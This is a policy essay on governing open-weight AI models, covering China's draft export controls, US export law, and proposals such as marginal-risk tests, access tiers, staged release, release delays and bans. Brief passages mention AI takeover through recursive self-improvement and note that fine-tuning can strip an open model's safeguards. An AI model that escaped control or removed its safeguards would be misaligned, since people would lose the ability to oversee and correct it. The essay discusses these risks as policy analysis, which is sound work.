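The government had considered harsher measures in the summer. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of its three anonymous sources said the discussion covered open models as well as closed ones. One said officials also talked about making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might have applied only to future models. Two weeks later, Yang reported that the measures could appear in the next revision of the export catalogue (*China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, 2026).

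At a meeting in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a stricter system for open models. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced models would have to pass a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court printed a summary. The October draft contains no general security review for open releases.

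Between the talks and the draft, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many people took this as an instruction to keep publishing weights. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that they read too much into one line. The phrase about openness dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Xi next said that countries should "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

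In its October explanation, the ministry repeats both of Xi's phrases, saying the AI controls are meant to keep AI secure and controllable and to encourage open source and sharing. The draft restricts private transfers and a few dangerous technologies but lets most open releases continue. It is a first attempt at the balance Webster described, and it favours openness more than the July talks had suggested.

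Webster also explains what China gains from open models. They showed that China was not as far behind as people had thought, and they put Chinese technology into products around the world. People who build on Qwen may buy Alibaba's cloud services. Publishing also helps companies that are short of chips, because many users then run the models on other people's machines. Cheap open models also put pressure on American competitors' prices. Xinhua reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year before July 2026.

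He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to change its mind, since anyone who used a private model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. He wrote this on August 17, before Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights. The ministries drafted their list with cyberattacks in mind and still made open release easy. They apparently judged that specific entries on malicious code and finding software flaws would be enough, though hacking ability is hard to separate from general programming skill.

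The draft may matter less in China than it would in other countries. Webster points out that the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights by law or by other means. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have published their models because officials did not object strongly enough, and officials could change that with a telephone call, without revising the catalogue.

### The US exemption for published technology

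The US Export Administration Regulations, by contrast, do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website open to everyone is enough, and the owner does not need a licence or have to notify anyone. OpenAI could therefore publish gpt-oss worldwide, including in countries to which Nvidia may not sell its best chips.

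The US exemption depends on how the developer releases the weights. A model under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to pass it on, clearly qualifies. The first Llama model probably did not qualify when Meta gave it only to approved researchers. A licence that lets people download a model but limits redistribution is harder to classify.

The exemption exists partly because a government cannot usefully license the export of something foreigners can already read, and partly because requiring a licence to publish may violate freedom of speech. In the 1990s the government required licences for publishing encryption software, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the rules violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Weights might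 get less protection than source code because hardly anyone learns anything by reading them, whereas programmers read source code to learn from one another.

Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption. The department has already done this for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, which it has controlled since 2020 even if somebody posts them online. A similar exception for dangerous models would require American developers to get a licence before publishing. It would probably face a court challenge and would not affect files posted from China.

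### What the January 2025 rule did

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to a general export control on weights. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a new category of controlled technology for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone exporting such weights would have needed a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. The Commerce Department would normally have refused licences for other destinations.

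The rule did not control published weights, because the department judged that, for the time being, the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence outweighed the risks. The department also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, reasoning that restricting them would achieve little when a better model was freely available. Each time a more powerful open model was released, the rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models.

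The rule also covered certain weights that foreign companies produced with advanced American chips, wherever the training took place. A foreign company could avoid the rule by publishing the weights. Moonshot, for example, would have had to consider American law before selling a large enough closed model to a customer in a third country, but not before releasing the same model's weights to everyone.

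None of this took effect in practice, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department kept its power to send letters to individual companies, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026. It is uncertain whether such a letter could stop a developer from publishing weights. Export law treats unpublished weights as ordinary technology, but publishing them removes them from its scope. An order against publishing would also raise the questions in Bernstein's case again.

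### Chokepoints, and developers in other countries

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". Before release, a government can act on the developer or its chip supply. Afterwards, it can act on the hosts and cloud companies that the largest models still need. American law also restricts some help that Americans may give to foreign military intelligence agencies, and the restriction can apply even when the technology is public. An engineer who tuned a free model for such an agency could be breaking the law, although downloading the model was legal.

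These controls are strongest against companies within the government's reach. Washington put Z.ai, then known in English as Zhipu, on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The listing may have made training harder, but it gave Washington no say over what Z.ai did with the models. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out that banning Chinese models in the United States would not stop people elsewhere from using them.

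Beijing's reach is similarly limited, because the draft applies to technology leaving China and so doesn't cover Meta in California or Mistral in Paris. Beijing does have some power over Chinese companies that move abroad, because their founders, staff and owners often remain tied to China. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. Reuters' sources said China had also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups had broken export law by moving overseas. The new registration rule would let officials learn of such a takeover earlier.

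Acting alone, China or the United States can only limit open models to the level of the best one published elsewhere. It would also give up the influence its own developers would have gained, which is a strong reason not to go first. To keep a particular level of ability from becoming public, the two governments would have to act together, along with any other country whose companies could reach that level. They have taken small steps toward cooperation. AsiaOne reports that they agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

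They would also need to agree on how to define the models covered. China's draft reportedly sets its limit by the number of weights, while the 2025 American rule used the number of training operations. Kimi K3 is well over the Chinese limit but probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the American rule would not have covered it even if Moonshot had kept it closed.

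## Proposals for deciding which models may be released openly

Developers mostly decide for themselves which models to publish. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Proposals to replace these private decisions range from barring downloads of the most capable models to making companies publish every model they sell. Nearly all the proposals require someone to judge the models, and most would fail to keep a dangerous model from the public if one capable country refused to take part.

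### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on open models, would judge a release by what it adds to dangers that already exist:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the model − expected harm if it does not.

A comparison of the risk with and without an open model includes, in both cases, everything else attackers can use, such as search engines and other models, and everything defenders do to stop them. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps, in which an assessor names the threat, estimates the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. When they checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

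Toh and Jain report that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, similarly concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. They say it recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor models and act as they improved. Zhang notes that the NTIA and the UK's AI Security Institute both count withholding frontier weights among the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to withhold them.

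The risk attributed to a new open model depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, 1,000 criminals a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 1% would succeed, or 10 attacks. With the models already available, 2% succeed, or 20 attacks. A new open model would raise this to 2.5%, or 25 attacks, so its marginal risk is five successful attacks a year. Compared with a world without AI, the increase would be 15. If defenders used the new model to stop seven of these 25 attacks, 18 would succeed, two fewer than if the model had not been released.

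The rule also allows small increases in risk to add up, a weakness OpenAI's researchers pointed out when they tested gpt-oss. If a regulator permits any release that adds no more than five attacks a year, six developers in turn could add five each and raise the yearly total from 20 to 50. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a stricter threshold. But no single developer is responsible for the total, and each has a commercial reason to leave restraint to the next one.

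A regulator could instead set a ceiling of, say, 40 attacks. It would then have to refuse the fifth model, even though that model adds no more than any of the four before it. Its developer could fairly complain, and the refusal would achieve nothing if a foreign company published a similar model the following week.

Tse and colleagues also suggest basing the level of scrutiny on how far a model is behind the best closed models, with only light checks for those far behind. They combine this with fixed "red lines", which are necessary because an open model can be far behind the newest closed models and still be more dangerous than any earlier open model.

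### Closing the most capable tier to download

Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM) sorts models into three tiers. Anyone could download Tier 1 models, which are for learning and deliberately limited in ability. Tier 2 models are for research and development. The weaker ones might be open, while the stronger ones would either require registration and identity checks or stay on a provider's servers. Nobody could download Tier 3 models, which are at or near the frontier, but vetted organisations could use them through services that record the organisations' activity.

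An assessor would rate each model from one to three on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. The highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety).

A classroom assistant that turned out to be excellent at hacking would therefore go into Tier 3, as would a model with modest abilities sold to run equipment on a power grid.

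The reason for the closed tier is that a developer evaluates one set of weights, but people then use thousands of altered versions that nobody has evaluated. This hardly matters for a weak model, since even the worst version cannot do much harm. Toh and Jain argue that the expected harm rises with capability until it outweighs the benefits of openness.

Two of the criteria work poorly for open-weight models. The autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or launch other agents. An open-weight model's place on that scale depends largely on the software around it, which anyone can write. An assessor would have to rate what somebody could make the model do, which would put most good programming models of 2026 near the top. Under the safety criterion, if people have shown that they can remove a model's safeguards, it gets the narrowest access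 in its tier or provisionally moves up a tier. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any open model's safeguards, a strict assessor could close nearly all of Tier 2 to open release.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would almost certainly have gone into Tier 3. Companies and governments that run such models to avoid depending on a provider would have had to depend on one again. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their plan puts capability in fewer hands, and they hope to limit this with a broad Tier 2 and structured access to Tier 3 for researchers and auditors.

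Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers. An international body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the internet's technical standards. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because companies follow internet standards so that their products can connect to everyone else's, whereas a model would work just as well if its developer ignored the tiers.

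### Releasing in stages as the tests come back

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. The developer can publish a green-zone model because its risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious changes. A yellow-zone model needs precautions, such as giving approved researchers access first, or offering a hosted service while evaluation continues. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

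The developer chooses a zone by considering where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, and how much harm society can withstand. The same model could therefore be red this year and yellow next year if defences improve. Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, and they consider it necessary to test models after hostile fine-tuning.

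The yellow zone is the framework's weak point, and Tse and colleagues recognise that many of its usual precautions stop working once the weights are public. A staged release is useful if the developer might learn something along the way and decide not to go on. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example, but Z.ai, which helped write the framework, had announced a two-week pause at the outset, so the pause worked more like a short delay than a test the model could have failed.

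People who favour testing before release disagree about what to do when the results are unclear. Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) instead proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at a lower cost.

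Both rules are hard to apply because current tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. Özcan and colleagues' rule might keep a very capable model closed indefinitely, because its developer could never prove it safe. Under the default of openness, a developer might publish a dangerous model before anyone proves the danger. Only the mistake of keeping a model closed can be reversed, which is a good reason for caution when the possible harm is extreme. It is a weaker reason for most models, because a delay also deprives the people who would have used them.

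In August 2025, the essay in AI Frontiers supported its position by observing that the best models then gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". By August 2026, an open model could build working attacks on a browser engine. The essay accepts that governments could require outside evaluation before release and a written justification for publishing, so its position is closer to that of Özcan and colleagues than it first appears.

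### Mandatory tests and who would set the pass mark

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he denied wanting a ban on open models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks the tests should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

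Masnick (2026) was unconvinced, writing in a headline on the technology blog Techdirt that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that other critics, including David Sacks, feared regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape safety rules that keep out competitors.

How a test affects open models depends on what counts as passing. If a model passes by being unable to give serious help with a biological attack, an open model can pass as easily as a closed one. If it can also pass by having safeguards that block such help, a capable closed model may pass while an equally capable open one fails, because users can remove the open model's safeguards. That difference may be justified, but it would amount to a ban on open models above a certain level of ability.

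Anthropic's proposal would also apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. These limits would exempt start-ups and universities. They leave a gap for open models, since the damage from published weights does not depend on how much the developer earns.

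An American licensing system would also raise the free-speech questions raised by Bernstein's case over encryption software. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. When officials license speech, American courts generally expect clear criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 gave no details of the security concern, so it would be a poor model for licensing decisions.

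### Delay until defences catch up

A delay rule would give defenders some time to work with a hosted model before anybody could download one of equal ability. Security researchers follow a similar practice when they find a flaw in software, usually telling the maintainers before the public.

They already get some time from the capability lag. Let L be the lag, A the time before defenders can use the closed model, and D the time they then need to find flaws, write repairs and get them installed. The extra delay they need is

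H = A + D − L,

or zero if that is negative. Take the measured lag in hacking, about four to seven months, and suppose that A is one month and D is eight (both invented). Open models would have to wait another two to five months. D is the hardest number to know, because a browser may update itself overnight while a hospital scanner may never get a repair.

A fixed delay also works only if defenders keep up with new flaws. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new closed model comes out every three months and exposes 1,000 flaws, but maintainers can repair only 800 in that time. They finish with the first model's flaws after 3.75 months, but the backlog grows, and they finish with the eighth model's flaws nine months after its launch. A six-month delay would be long enough at first but too short within two years, so adding maintainers would help more than lengthening the delay.

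Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to the danger of an AI takeover. If the leading closed models were safe and the open ones were not, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and prepare. The essay therefore accepts waiting to see whether open weights prove unsustainable, rather than putting political effort into a ban now.

The calculation gives a very different result in biology. Amodei warns that capable models might quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while defence would take several years even in the best case, as the American Covid vaccine effort showed. If D is three years and the lag is six months, the extra delay is two and a half years. Random Developer (2025), in *Random Developer's Shortform*, raises a more basic objection. Responsible disclosure of software flaws depends on somebody being able to fix them,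 but many weaknesses in the physical world have no fix or only a very expensive one, so a wait for defences against them might never end.

People also disagree about whether defenders gain more from waiting or from having the weights. The July open-weights letter, in the copy published by Microsoft (2026), argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned toward that view for hacking, at least in the short term, since an attacker needs only one working exploit and a defender has to guard against all of them.

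### Proposals for more openness

AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies automate their work with tools they can only rent from a few companies. It adds that licensing and liability rules favour closed developers, as SB 1047 would have done. The argument shows that restricting open release has harms, but not that they always outweigh the benefits. It is strongest for models that could do only limited harm even if misused, and AI Frontiers itself accepts limits on technology with no plausible lawful use.

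The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes offering American laboratories protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, in return for regular open releases. The leading laboratories want Congress to grant this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Laboratories that used the "safe harbour" would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so developers who need to plan ahead often choose Qwen or DeepSeek.

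Unlike most of the other proposals, the safe harbour would work without China's agreement. Its weakness is that the laboratories would be publishing reluctantly. They could meet the schedule by releasing weak models that nobody wants, or welcome a failed evaluation that let them keep the legal protection without publishing anything. The law would need to specify how capable the models must be and who chooses the evaluators. Closer cooperation between the few leading companies could also reduce the competition that the plan is meant to increase.

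Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, goes much further and asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights on launch day. Gold thinks this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. But the law would make the most dangerous commercial models available to everyone without safeguards. It would also exempt models that companies use only internally, so a laboratory could keep its best system to itself.

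Hedlin proposes that the US government make safer open-weight models a national priority. This could improve the models that honest users run, and American models might displace Chinese ones in many products, but attackers would still choose whichever model served them best.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the debate concentrates on the wrong models. danielms, who works for a company that hosts open models, is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until nobody can control them. The paper argues that open models are not capable enough to start this process and that the developers using them lack the computing power, while closed laboratories have stronger internal models and far more chips. On this view, the remedy would be to stop frontier development, which does not require a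 ban on open weights. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development.

This argument is persuasive for now on the danger of losing control, which Tse and colleagues leave out of their framework because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But the argument does not deal with criminals who use existing open models. Pausing only the closed laboratories would shorten the defenders' head start, since open models would catch up within months. After that, the danger from criminals would keep growing unless the pause also applied to open developers.

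### What a ban would involve

In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington and Beijing had both signalled plans to restrict open weights. In November, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, all of which depend on who would have to obey it.

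A ban on publishing would work only against developers on a government's own territory, and only before they released the weights. A ban on hosting and distribution would make existing files less convenient to get but would not remove them, as with GLM-5.2.

Some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei, whose company might have gained customers from the ban, objected that it would probably not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares such a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. It says those tariffs have raised prices, and predicts that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and provoke retaliation.

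The harshest proposals would punish people for possessing certain models. According to AI Frontiers, members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills that would make it a crime to upload some open models, or even to download them. Such a law, like a ban on possessing models that are good at hacking, would apply mostly to people with lawful reasons for having the files.

An American ban on publishing weights would have the same effect on national sovereignty as a decision by Meta to stop releasing them. A government that had built its national model on Llama could keep its copy but would have to look elsewhere for a successor.

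### When one country declines

The table shows who would apply each main rule, what evidence they would need, and how well the rule would work if one country with capable developers refused to adopt it.

| Rule | Who would apply it | Evidence | If one capable country declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Developers now, or a regulator | Comparison with existing models and tools | Its releases raise the baseline, so similar models elsewhere pass |
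| Closed top tier | AI safety institutes | Tests of dangerous abilities, autonomy and purpose | People download Tier 3 models from that country |
| Staged release | Developers with outside evaluators | Tests after hostile fine-tuning | Its developers can skip the stages |
| Delay | A regulator or the developers | Capability lag and progress with repairs | The shortest delay anywhere decides the date |
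| Antitrust safe harbour | Congress and independent evaluators | A risk evaluation of each model | American releases continue |
| Ban on publishing | National governments | A legal definition of the banned models | The files remain available from abroad |

Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China. China also has diplomatic reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. The Atlantic Council reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping presented China as a provider of public goods in AI, a day after 29 countries set up the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. If Washington and Beijing agreed to withhold models, governments that had accepted China's offer could see this as two rich countries keeping the best technology for themselves.

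Amodei concedes that mandatory testing would be effective only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. A simple game with invented scores shows why biology might be easier to agree on than hacking. Two countries each decide whether to release a dangerous AI model openly. A country that releases alone gains three points in trade and influence, and if both release, each gains one. Once either has released, the model is available everywhere, so both suffer the same harm, h.

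If h is two, as it might be for a moderately useful hacking tool, a country that publishes alone gets 3 − 2 = 1, which is more than the zero it gets if both hold back. If the other country publishes first, following it gives 1 − 2 = −1, while holding back gives −2. Each country therefore does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does, so both end up at −1 when they could have had zero.

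If h is ten, as it might be for a model that helped cause a pandemic, a country that published alone would end up at −7. Neither country would want to publish as long as it trusted the other to hold back, so an agreement would need little enforcement between governments beyond a way to check each other's models. The governments would have to agree on what the tests showed, and each would have to restrain its own companies, because a company that publishes gains the customers and bears very little of the harm.
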